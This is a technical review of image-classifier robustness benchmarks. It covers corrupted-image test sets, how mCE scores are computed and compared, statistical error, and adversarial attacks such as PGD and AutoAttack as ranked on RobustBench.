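Hu and colleagues call their corrupted MNIST set MNIST-C and cite Mu and Gilmer for it, but they used a different set. They describe the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, from Gaussian noise to JPEG compression, at five severities. That makes 750,000 corrupted test images, compared with 150,000 in Mu and Gilmer's published set. *RECAP* (Zhang, 2026) also uses the name MNIST-C for an adaptation of ImageNet-C to MNIST, which includes Gaussian noise and has five severities. The ImageNet-C corruptions and Mu and Gilmer's have only six in common: shot noise, impulse noise, glass blur, motion blur, fog and brightness.

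The two versions differ greatly on motion blur. A plain network gets 93.67% accuracy on the published set. On the most severe blur in Hu and colleagues' set, the best of 30 networks gets 61.07% and the worst 18.59%. Judged by accuracy alone, the published blur is about as hard as the first or second severity level in Hu and colleagues' set, but this comparison is loose because the networks differ.

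Their results also suggest that the ImageNet-C recipe does not transfer well to small images of digits. The table gives the highest accuracy that any of the 30 networks reached:

| Severity | Motion blur | Defocus blur | Elastic transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.29% | 95.69% | 99.07% |
| 2 | 90.04% | 84.91% | 17.58% |
| 3 | 78.19% | 43.40% | 97.75% |
| 4 | 65.58% | 20.46% | 94.33% |
| 5 | 61.07% | 18.30% | 71.43% |

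For elastic transformation, level 2 is far harder than level 5, so a higher severity number does not always mean a harder test. On the most severe defocus blur, none of the 30 networks classifies more than about one digit in five correctly. They may all be fragile, but it is at least as likely that the blur has destroyed many of the digits. Mu and Gilmer's second criterion is meant to exclude such images. Hendrycks and Dietterich set their levels for photographs, so anyone who runs the same code on MNIST has to check again that the images still match their labels.

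Mixing the versions can produce misleading rankings. Zhang reports a relative mCE (a measure of how much accuracy a classifier loses to corruption, compared with a baseline model) of 34.1% for a new classifier on MNIST-C. Mu and Gilmer report between 234% and 579% for the five defended or alternative models they tested on MNIST-C. Lower is better, but these figures don't show which classifier is more robust, because both the images and the baselines differ. Zhang's baseline is AlexNet, an older image network, while Mu and Gilmer's is their own small convolutional network.

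TensorFlow's *mnist_corrupted* wraps the published MNIST-C files, and pytorch-ood's loader downloads them directly. A paper that reports five severities on MNIST-C must have used different files.

Fashion-MNIST has the same problem. Preble and colleagues did not use Fashion-MNIST-C. They padded the images to 32 by 32 pixels because the corruption library rejects smaller ones, which put a black border two pixels wide around each one. Each garment reaches the edge of the original image along its longest side, so blur mixes some of the border into the garment. They also ran each experiment ten times, with new random corruptions each time. This shows how much a score depends on chance, which a fixed file cannot do, but it doesn't give other researchers the same images to repeat the test on.

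### JPEG files and plain arrays

A fixed set can still differ from the test its makers describe if saving the images changes them, as JPEG compression did to the severity-5 noise in ImageNet-C. Ford and colleagues also tested an ordinarily trained version of the same network, and the averages over all five severities show that compression mostly hurts the version trained on noise:

| Accuracy on Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C | Noise added in memory | Released JPEG files |
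|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| Gaussian augmentation, σ up to 0.4 | 67.5% | 40.3% |
| Gain from augmentation | 27.2 points | 3.7 points |

Gaussian augmentation appears to help a lot on the in-memory images but only a little on the files. This is probably because JPEG compression rounds off the fine detail in each block of 8 by 8 pixels, which gives noise that was independent from pixel to pixel a faint block structure. A network that saw only independent noise during training seems to learn to handle that exact kind, so compression reduces its advantage over the ordinary network, which never learned to handle such noise.

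Compression can also reverse the ranking of two networks. In mild fog (severity 1), the ordinary network was more accurate than the augmented one in memory (67.3% against 65.1%), but less accurate on the compressed files (61.3% against 62.9%). The same reversal occurs at severities 2 and 3, and at the three mildest levels of the contrast corruption. Accuracy on compressed foggy images depends on resistance to both fog and JPEG artefacts, and Gaussian augmentation helps with the artefacts. It raised accuracy from 56.2% to 63.6% on the benchmark's separate JPEG corruption, tested in memory.

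Applying the corruptions in memory avoids this, but Ford and colleagues could not do so for motion blur, snow or frost because they had trouble installing the software that the original code needs. For those three corruptions, they have results only on the compressed files.

CIFAR-10-C does not require this choice because its files are plain arrays, as are those of the published MNIST-C. JPEG compression is one of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, but it does not affect the other 14. A gain from Gaussian augmentation on CIFAR-10-C is therefore closer to the table's in-memory column than to its JPEG column. A smaller gain on the released ImageNet-C files may be due as much to the file format as to the larger images.

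## How corruption scores are computed

A test on CIFAR-10-C gives 75 error rates, one per corruption and severity, and most papers reduce these to a single number. The simplest is corruption accuracy:

$$\text{corruption accuracy} = \frac{1}{15 \times 5}\sum_{c}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(1 - E^f_{s,c}\big)$$

Here *E* is the share of images that classifier *f* gets wrong under corruption *c* at severity *s*.

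Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to allow for some corruptions being harder than others, since fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does. Their corruption error (CE) divides the classifier's errors by those of a baseline model *b*:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s} E^b_{s,c}}$$

A CE of 0.8 on motion blur means the classifier makes 80% as many errors on blurred images as the baseline does. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average CE over all corruptions. Papers report it as a fraction or a percentage.

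Relative CE counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

$$\text{relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s}\big(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s}\big(E^b_{s,c} - E^b_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

It measures how much accuracy the classifier loses to the corruption, compared with what the baseline loses. Its average over corruptions is the relative mCE. (The formula as Hendrycks and Dietterich print it has no inner brackets, so it could mean subtracting the clean error only once. Their published scores fit only the version above.)

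A classifier can improve on one average and get worse on the other. On ImageNet-C, the baseline is AlexNet, which scores 100% on both by definition. ResNet-50, a later network, has an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105%. It makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its clean error is also much lower (23.9% against 43.5%), and corruption raises its error slightly more. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the gain on corrupted images came from better clean accuracy.

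### Motion blur on MNIST

Mu and Gilmer's MNIST-C results include a small example of the same disagreement. MNIST-C has only one severity per corruption, so the scores need no sum over severities. The baseline is a plain convolutional network, and one of the models compared with it was trained on PGD attacks.

| | Clean error | Error on motion blur | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.78% | 6.33% | 5.55 points |
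| PGD-trained network | 1.60% | 6.47% | 4.87 points |

The PGD-trained network's CE is 6.47/6.33 = 1.02, slightly worse than the baseline, while its relative CE is 4.87/5.55 = 0.88, 12% better. The network makes more errors than the baseline on both clean and blurred digits. Its relative CE is lower only because its error on clean digits is already higher, which makes the increase from blurring smaller.

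Relative CE is informative only alongside the error on clean images, because a higher clean error improves relative CE if the error on corrupted images stays the same. For example, a program that labels every image "1" has the same error rate with and without blur, so its relative CE is 0.

Both ratios also become very large when a corruption barely affects the baseline. The brightness corruption in MNIST-C raises the plain network's error by 1.90 points and the PGD-trained network's by 53.76 points, which gives a relative CE of 2,830%. The PGD-trained network's relative mCE over all 15 corruptions is 449%, and leaving out brightness would reduce it to 279%. Its average error is 21.2%, only 2.3 times the plain network's 9.3%.

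### How the baseline affects the ranking

Dividing by a baseline's errors gives more weight to corruptions that the baseline handles well. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's error on ImageNet-C as 88.6% for Gaussian noise, 78.6% for motion blur and 56.5% for brightness. A one-point drop in a classifier's error on brightness therefore lowers its mCE 1.57 times as much as a one-point drop on Gaussian noise.

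Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong, in which case the mCE is simply the average error. For a single corruption this is right. As *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) points out, a shared baseline cannot change the order of models on any individual corruption. It can change their order on the average, though. Suppose there are only two corruptions:

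| | Error on brightness | Error on noise | Average error | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | 80% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Classifier A | 10% | 40% | 25% | 0.50 |
| Classifier B | 15% | 32% | 23.5% | 0.575 |

B makes fewer errors overall, but A has the better mCE because the two scores weight the corruptions differently. If the baseline erred equally often on both corruptions, B would do better on both scores.

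### Why published numbers do not match

Papers use "mCE" both for errors divided by a baseline's errors and for plain error rates. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), a paper on training with mixtures of altered images, divides by AlexNet's errors on ImageNet-C but leaves the errors undivided on CIFAR-10-C, where it calls the score "unnormalized corruption error". Some later papers drop the word "unnormalized". *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) has a CIFAR-10-C table headed mCE with a value of 0.315 for motion blur. This is a plain error rate of 31.5%, but a reader could take it to mean less than a third of a baseline's errors. *FDSML* (2026) uses "CE" for plain classification error.

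Patel, Kaphle and colleagues (2026) define mCE in *ODF-Net* as 100 minus corruption accuracy, and warn in a footnote that their values are not comparable with mCE values calculated by dividing by a baseline's errors. Their smaller network has an mCE of 24.0% on CIFAR-10-C by their definition, but it would be 82.7% if the network's errors on each corruption were divided by those of their own ResNet-18 baseline.

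Papers that divide by a baseline's errors use different baselines. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* uses a single ResNet-18, and *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of corrupted Tamil handwriting, uses VGG16-BN. *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) divides each compressed network's errors by those of its own uncompressed original, so the divisor changes within one table. A compressed VGG-19 gets 98.4%, slightly more robust than its original, and a compressed MobileNetV2 gets 105.1%, slightly less robust than its original. These scores do not show which of the two makes fewer errors on corrupted images. On clean images the VGG-19 is much less accurate, at 74.2% against 88.9%.

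Papers can report different errors for the same baseline. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different processing for ImageNet-C, and cites the paper its AlexNet values come from. It also reports the average error alongside the mCE, which avoids most of these problems.

Papers also differ in how many corruptions they average over. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, uses the standard 15 at all five severities. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* and *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) add the four validation corruptions, for a total of 19. *FDSML* lists 18, omitting defocus blur. On ImageNet-C, including the four extra corruptions lowers AlexNet's average error only modestly, from 78.9% to 78.1%, but many papers claim improvements of about that size.

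The choice of severities usually matters more. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) and *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) use only severity 5, the hardest level. Mahfoozi and colleagues report each severity separately. Their most accurate model gets 70.2% at severity 1 and 51.4% at severity 5. Its mean over the five levels is 61.3%, so reporting only severity 5 would lower its score by about ten points.

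| CIFAR-10-C scores in | Corruptions | Severities | Errors divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 15 | mean of all five | nothing |
| Da Silva and colleagues | 15 | all five | each network's uncompressed original |
| *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* | 19 | all five | one ResNet-18 |
| Mahfoozi and colleagues | 19 | each separately | nothing |
| Nam and colleagues | 15 | only the fifth | nothing |

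If a paper reports the error rate for every corruption and severity, readers can compute whichever score they need, but they cannot recover those error rates from the mCE alone.

### How much of a difference is chance

When two papers do use the same conventions, a small difference may still come from the particular images in the test set. For a classifier with accuracy *p* on *n* independent images, the standard error is

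$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 80% accuracy on 10,000 images, this is 0.4 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 0.8 points in each direction.

CIFAR-10-C has 750,000 corrupted images, and putting that number into the formula gives a standard error of only 0.05 points. This is much too small, because the benchmark contains just 10,000 different photographs. A cat that looks like a dog at severity 1 will probably still look like a dog at severity 5, so the second result adds little information. If accuracy is the same at every severity and the results for one photograph at any two severities have correlation ρ, averaging over the five severities gives

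$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{mean}} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\;\sqrt{\frac{1+4\rho}{5}}$$

Five independent test sets (ρ = 0) would reduce the standard error from 0.4 to 0.18 points. With ρ = 0.5 it would fall only to 0.31, and with ρ = 1 it would stay at 0.4.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) deals with the same problem in tests of language models, where several questions can refer to one passage of text. It recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the similarity of results within each group. For CIFAR-10-C, averaging the 75 results for each photograph gives 10,000 numbers. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by 100, the square root of 10,000.

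A comparison of two classifiers should also pair their results image by image. Many of the same images are hard for both, and subtracting one result from the other cancels this shared difficulty. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the paired standard error as the standard deviation of the per-image differences divided by √*n*, where *n* is the number of images. It is smaller than the unpaired standard error whenever the two classifiers' results are positively correlated.

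Suppose one classifier gets 8,000 of 10,000 images right and another gets 8,100. If we treat the results as independent, the 1.0-point difference has a standard error of 0.56 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Now suppose that only the first classifier is right on 300 images, only the second is right on 400, and both are right or both wrong on the rest. The paired standard error is then 0.26 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Calculating the paired standard error requires both classifiers' results on each image, not just their published accuracies.

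In the MNIST-C example, the PGD-trained network makes 647 errors on blurred digits and the plain network makes 633. This difference of 14 would be statistically significant only if about 50 digits or fewer were misclassified by exactly one of the networks. Two networks trained so differently probably differ on more digits than that, so the CE of 1.02 is best treated as a tie. On clean digits, the PGD-trained network makes 160 errors and the plain network 78. That difference is much too large to be chance, and it lowers the relative CE to 0.88.

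These standard errors describe how one trained network would do on other images. They don't include the variation between training runs, which matters because a paper about a training method also has to show that the method would work again. Networks trained in the same way still differ because of the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the training images. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds and found that final accuracies around 90.5% were as common as those around 91.0%. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found some networks that scored above 95% when the average was 94.42%. They were no better than the others on new images, so picking the best of several runs raises the score without improving the classifier.

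Accuracy on a single corruption can vary far more between training runs than clean accuracy does. When Patel and colleagues trained their ResNet-18 baseline with three seeds, the standard deviation was 0.32 points for clean accuracy and 0.23 for motion blur, but 3.75 for Gaussian noise. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but the choice of test images would account for about half a point at most, so these networks differ in how well they handle noise. The average over all corruptions is usually steadier. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) reports an average error of 11.1% for AugMix on CIFAR-10-C, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points over ten runs.

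The baseline error in an mCE also comes from a training run, so it can vary. If Patel and colleagues had divided by the error of a ResNet-18 that was one standard deviation better on Gaussian noise, every other network's CE on that corruption would have been 11% higher. *uTHCD-C* lists its baseline as 1.00 ± 0.00 because the baseline is divided by itself, so the zero doesn't measure variation between training runs.

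A "±" in a table needs a label because it may be a standard error over images, a standard deviation over training runs or a 95% interval for the mean of those runs. Mahfoozi and colleagues give the clean CIFAR-10 accuracy of their ordinary network as 0.715 ± 0.008 in two tables, but they call the 0.008 a standard deviation in one and a 95% interval in the other. With five runs, the usual 95% interval for the mean extends 1.24 standard deviations on each side, so at least one of the labels is probably wrong.

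## Adversarial attack suites and the RobustBench leaderboard

Testing more images and training more networks makes estimates of corruption accuracy more precise. Robust accuracy can still be overestimated, because the attack may fail to find perturbations that cause misclassifications. Two recent papers attacked small, ordinarily trained networks on Fashion-MNIST with the same stated epsilon, 0.1. One reports a robust accuracy of 60% and the other 0%.

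### FGSM and PGD

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, takes a single step:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\big(x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, so nearly every pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the image, no other change within the L-infinity limit could raise it more. Real networks are not linear, so the gradient at the original image may no longer point towards higher loss at a distance of ε.

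PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size. The projection Π clips each pixel value to stay within ε of its original value and between 0 and 1. The attack usually starts from a random point within the limit. Careful testers restart it several times and count an image as an error if any run succeeds. For an L2 limit, the attack divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs.

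PGD never reaches the edge of the allowed set if its steps are too short or too few. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) sets the step size α to 2.5ε divided by the number of steps, so the steps always add up to 2.5ε. A one-step attack can make a classifier look much more robust than it is. On MNIST with ε = 0.20, the paper's most robust classifier kept about 81% accuracy under FGSM, which takes one step, and 53% under PGD with 40 steps.

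### The Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and look for an error. The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017 looks for the smallest change that causes one. Its most common version uses the L2 norm:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\max\Big(z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i,\; 0\Big)$$

The *z* values are the network's raw scores for each class, and the highest score determines the label. The second term is positive while the correct class has the highest score and reaches zero when another class matches it. The constant *c* sets the weight of this term relative to the size of the change, and a binary search finds the smallest *c* that still produces an error. DeepFool, another minimum-distance attack, treats the decision boundary as flat, moves the image to it and repeats until the label changes.

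These attacks give a distance for each image and need no ε. Robust accuracy is then the share of images that are classified correctly and whose distance exceeds a chosen limit. On CIFAR-10, Khan and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.194 for a classifier that compares each image with one learned example per class. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has an L2 norm about 28 times as large.

They also trained a version with a penalty for stretching the distances between similar images. It did better than the unpenalised version under PGD but had the same average distance, 0.194, under Carlini-Wagner. Whether the penalty helped on CIFAR-10 therefore depends on the attack and its norm. Carlini-Wagner's thorough search is also slow. They allowed it up to 9,000 optimisation steps per image, compared with 20 for PGD.

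### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to remove the choice of settings. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the previous ones failed to change:

1. APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It raises the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss.
2. APGD-T runs the same kind of search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), and aims at one wrong class at a time.
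3. FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class.
4. Square Attack changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the network's outputs, never its gradient.

The four have different weaknesses, so a defect that stops one often leaves another working. Suppose somebody multiplies all of a network's scores by 100. Every label stays the same, so the network is exactly as robust as before. But if the right class led by 2 points, it now leads by 200, and the probability of any other class is at most e⁻²⁰⁰. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to zero, and so does the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. FGSM then returns the original image and reports a correct label. The DLR loss avoids the problem:

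$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. The factor of 100 appears above and below the line and cancels.

The difference can be small for a network without such a defect. Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a copy of the RobustBench leaderboard's documentation, gives an example with 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network classifies 29 correctly under plain PGD, 27 under APGD-CE, and 26 after the DLR loss is added.

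Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic defences with AutoAttack. According to Khan and colleagues, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but one defence. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight.

AutoAttack is slow on large networks. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) reports AutoAttack times of about 114.6 and 177.0 hours for RobustBench's top two CIFAR-10 models. The attack it proposes needs far less computation and succeeded more often than AutoAttack on 54 of 60 CIFAR-10 models, so the robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack is only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy.

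### Which epsilon?

The usual L-infinity limit is 0.3 on MNIST, the value Mądry and colleagues used, and 8/255 (about 0.031) on CIFAR-10. The MNIST limit is nearly ten times as large because the digits are almost black and white. With ε = 0.3, a black pixel can rise to 0.3 and a white one can fall to 0.7, so the digit stays readable and a threshold at 0.5 can undo the attack. The same change would remove much of the contrast in a photograph.

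Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST, but its garments differ in shades of grey, so neither standard fits well. Researchers have not agreed on a value. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses 0.1 and 0.2. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Chowdhury, 2025) gives 0.1 in the text and 0.01 in a figure.

The choice can decide the result. Durgule trained a small network in three ways and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD and three random starts:

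| Training on Fashion-MNIST | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The two adversarially trained networks are about two points apart at ε = 0.1 and 60 points apart at ε = 0.2.

At a stated ε of 0.1, Chowdhury's ordinary network kept 60.45% accuracy, while Durgule's got none of 10,000 images right. The networks differ, but the attack probably explains more of the difference, since Chowdhury used only FGSM. If Chowdhury actually used the ε of 0.01 given in the figure, the attack was also ten times smaller than stated.

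Chowdhury applies the same step of 0.1 to CIFAR-10, about three times the standard limit of 8/255, and reports 49.32% accuracy for an undefended network. RobustBench's ordinary network scores 0.00% at 8/255. Scaling may explain part of this gap too, because Chowdhury standardises colour images before they enter the network, and a step of 0.1 on that scale would be only about 0.025 on the scale from 0 to 1.

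Khan and colleagues avoid both problems. They undo the standardisation before each attack and redo it afterwards, and they plot accuracy at 41 values of ε from 0 to 0.4 on MNIST and 35 values from 0 to 0.067 on CIFAR-10. A reader can then look up the accuracy at whichever limit another paper used.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

The network with its scores multiplied by 100 is a simple example of gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail although misclassified images still exist close to the original. Rounding pixel values to a few levels also masks gradients, because it makes them zero almost everywhere. A random layer has the same effect because it gives a different gradient on every run, so successive steps of PGD may move the image in conflicting directions.

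Published tables sometimes contain signs that an attack has failed. PGD searches the same set of perturbations as FGSM with more steps, so it should find at least as many errors. John and Behmanush list a MobileNet on MNIST whose lowest accuracy is 10.22% under FGSM but 69.62% under PGD, so the PGD settings were probably poor. Another sign is low accuracy under random noise alongside high accuracy under attack.

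An adaptive attack is one that researchers design for a particular defence. If the defence rounds pixel values, the attack can use the real rounding step to compute the output, then treat that step as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient. This is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the defence draws random numbers *r*, the attack can average the gradient over *k* draws, a method called expectation over transformation:

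$$g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x L\big(f(x, r_j),\, y\big)$$

The second-placed network on RobustBench shows why it is worth adapting attacks to a specific defence. MeanSparse (2024) takes the first-placed network, which has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. Robust accuracy rises to 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack that uses BPDA to get past the new operation reduces it to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network.

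The attack also has to target the part of the system that determines the label. Khan and colleagues warn others about a mistake they made in early experiments, when they attacked their training penalty along with the classification loss. The penalty counteracted the attack, so the classifier looked much more robust than it was.

Testing a defence with an adaptive attack does not guarantee a reliable evaluation either. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Tramèr and colleagues, who broke many defences whose inventors had already attempted adaptive evaluations.

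### Reading robustness from the path of an attack

PGD produces a sequence of images, which some researchers have examined for signs of robustness. Durgule recorded this sequence for 3,000 correctly classified Fashion-MNIST images per network, with one random start and ε = 0.1. The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule therefore concludes that the loss curve is a poor indicator of robustness.

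This comparison uses two different perturbation limits. The curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the robust accuracies are 72.98% and 75.26%, so similar curves are to be expected. The experiment does show that the path at one ε gives little information about robustness at a larger one.

Durgule also measured how closely the gradients at successive steps of the attack agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Early in the attack, agreement averaged 0.758 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. The network that resists larger attacks had the less consistent gradients, so consistent gradients are not a sign of robustness.

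Durgule found that the networks differed most clearly in the step at which the label first changes. The ordinary network usually failed at the first step, while many images survived all 20 steps on the network trained at ε = 0.2. But robust accuracy already measures how many images survive every step. The accuracies in the table imply that about 85% and 89% of the correctly classified images survive at ε = 0.1 on the two adversarially trained networks, so this measure can't differ much between them either.

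### RobustBench: rules and rankings

RobustBench is meant to track real progress in a field where many of the thousands of papers overestimate robustness. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted network themselves. They also list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found with another attack, and rank the networks by that figure. AutoAttack flags results that may be unreliable, and the maintainers then try adaptive attacks and invite others to do so.

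A standard attack only gives comparable results on networks that it can attack properly. Croce and colleagues therefore exclude three kinds of defence:

- classifiers with zero gradients, such as those that round their inputs, because attacks without gradients are generally weaker
- classifiers with random components, because the label of an image can change from run to run and the gradients are noisy
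- classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for every image, because computing a gradient through that process is very difficult or expensive

"RobustBench: a standardized adversarial robustness benchmark" acknowledges that its restrictions on defences, such as excluding randomised ones, may bias the leaderboard. Randomness can really improve robustness, and some proofs of robustness depend on it. The maintainers chose to score fewer defences reliably, and they say they will relax the rules if better standard tests appear.

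Papers With Code 2's *Adversarial Robustness on CIFAR-10* is a community table without RobustBench's rules. Its top entry, a randomised network, has 82.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. That is about nine points above RobustBench's leader, but noisy gradients may account for the difference.

RobustBench has separate tracks for L-infinity attacks (ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10), L2 attacks (ε = 0.5) and common corruptions. The corruption track ranks networks by accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. RobustBench also has tracks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but none for MNIST or Fashion-MNIST.

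The leading L-infinity network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). *A Winning Hand* (2021), which combines several compressed networks into "decks", has the first three places on the corruption track.

| CIFAR-10 track | Network | Clean accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 1st | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| L-infinity, 2nd | the same with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% |
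| L-infinity, 3rd | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| Corruptions, 1st | CARD-Deck (LRR) | 96.56% | 92.78% |
| Corruptions, 2nd | single compressed network (LRR) | 96.66% | 90.94% |
| Corruptions, 3rd | CARD-Deck (binary) | 95.09% | 90.15% |

The L-infinity standings are from April 2026. The corruption standings are from the project's documentation. According to Ecosyste.ms, that documentation had not been updated between 31 March 2025 and the site's last check that September. The newest entry on the corruption track dates from 2022, so there may be better networks than the top-ranked one that nobody has submitted.

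Robust accuracy depends on the training data as well as the method. The top L-infinity model trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, which are not included in the leaderboard's column for extra data. In March 2021, the best robust accuracy was 66.56%.

Each of the six networks in the table appears on only one of the two tracks. Among the networks that appear on both, the ordinary network scores 0.00% against L-infinity attacks and 73.46% on corruptions. An adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 from 2021 scores 66.56% against L-infinity attacks, ranking 11th, and 82.82% on corruptions, ranking 14th of 17.

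### Are the attacks too easy to detect?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, object that AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images so much that a simple program can detect it. They attacked an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 and trained a detector on the strength of each spatial frequency in the images. They then multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of attacked images that the detector missed:

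| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Changes the label | Changes the label and escapes detection |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.08% | 0.00% |
| PGD | 99.27% | 0.00% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0.00% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 42.67% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.33% |

These figures are for a detector that uses a random forest classifier and takes only the image as input. Its published score implies that it also wrongly flagged about 8% of the clean images, if the test contained as many clean images as attacked ones.

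Attacks are easier to detect at higher resolution. On ImageNet pictures, AutoAttack images went undetected 11.00% of the time at 32 by 32 pixels and 4.33% at 64 by 64. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that results on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to practical uses of larger images.

Part of the contrast comes from the choice of network. A tiny perturbation is enough to change an undefended network's prediction, and Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool apply little more than that. AutoAttack's PGD steps use most of the 8/255 limit even when a much smaller perturbation would work. Networks on the leaderboard are trained to resist small changes, so an attack on them has to be larger and may be easier to detect, whichever method produces it.

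The main objection is that attackers can target the detector too, and none of the attacks in this experiment used any knowledge of it. An adaptive attack would look for a change that produces both a wrong label and a low detection score. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* notes that Carlini and Wagner had already broken several detectors. Judging by the table, an even simpler strategy would be to use Carlini-Wagner or DeepFool instead of AutoAttack.

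So the objection shows that AutoAttack is a poor test of a system that includes a detector, because it is not designed to evade detection. It does not show that AutoAttack overstates the weakness of the network itself. RobustBench scores measure only whether a perturbation within the limit can make the network give a wrong label.

### Random noise reported as an attack

John and Behmanush count random Gaussian noise as an attack and state its strength as ε, as they do for FGSM and PGD. But ε caps the change to each pixel value, and Gaussian noise has no such cap. Its strength has to be given as a standard deviation, σ, and they do not explain how their ε relates to σ. The noise figures are best read as corruption accuracy at an unknown σ.

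Some of them may also be mistakes. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, the lowest and highest accuracies are 4.79% and 21.24% under both noise and FGSM. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, they are 26.82% and 68.17% under both. Random noise and a gradient attack are very unlikely to produce the same four accuracies to a hundredth of a point. Either somebody copied one set of results into both tables, or the same test ran twice.

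Noise can also be part of the defence. *Studying Various Activation Functions* reports that Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 helped raise robust accuracy against FGSM on CIFAR-10 from 47.05% to 65.41%. The higher result came after adding noisy images to the training set, adding noise to the test images, and switching to a constant learning rate. With noise in both places but the original learning-rate schedule, robust accuracy was 55.95%, so about nine of the 18 points can be attributed to the noise. These results don't show how much of that gain came from the training noise and how much from the test noise.

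The order of the steps at test time matters even more, but the paper describes it inconsistently: in one passage noise is added to adversarial examples, and in another to the test images "prior to testing". If the noise comes after the attack, its L2 norm of about 5.5 is more than three times the most that FGSM can add at 8/255, and it may disrupt the adversarial perturbation. The score then applies only to an attacker who doesn't know about the noise, because one who does can average the gradient over many noise draws. If the noise comes before the attack, FGSM can compute its perturbation from the noisy image, and the score measures the combined effect of the noise and the attack.

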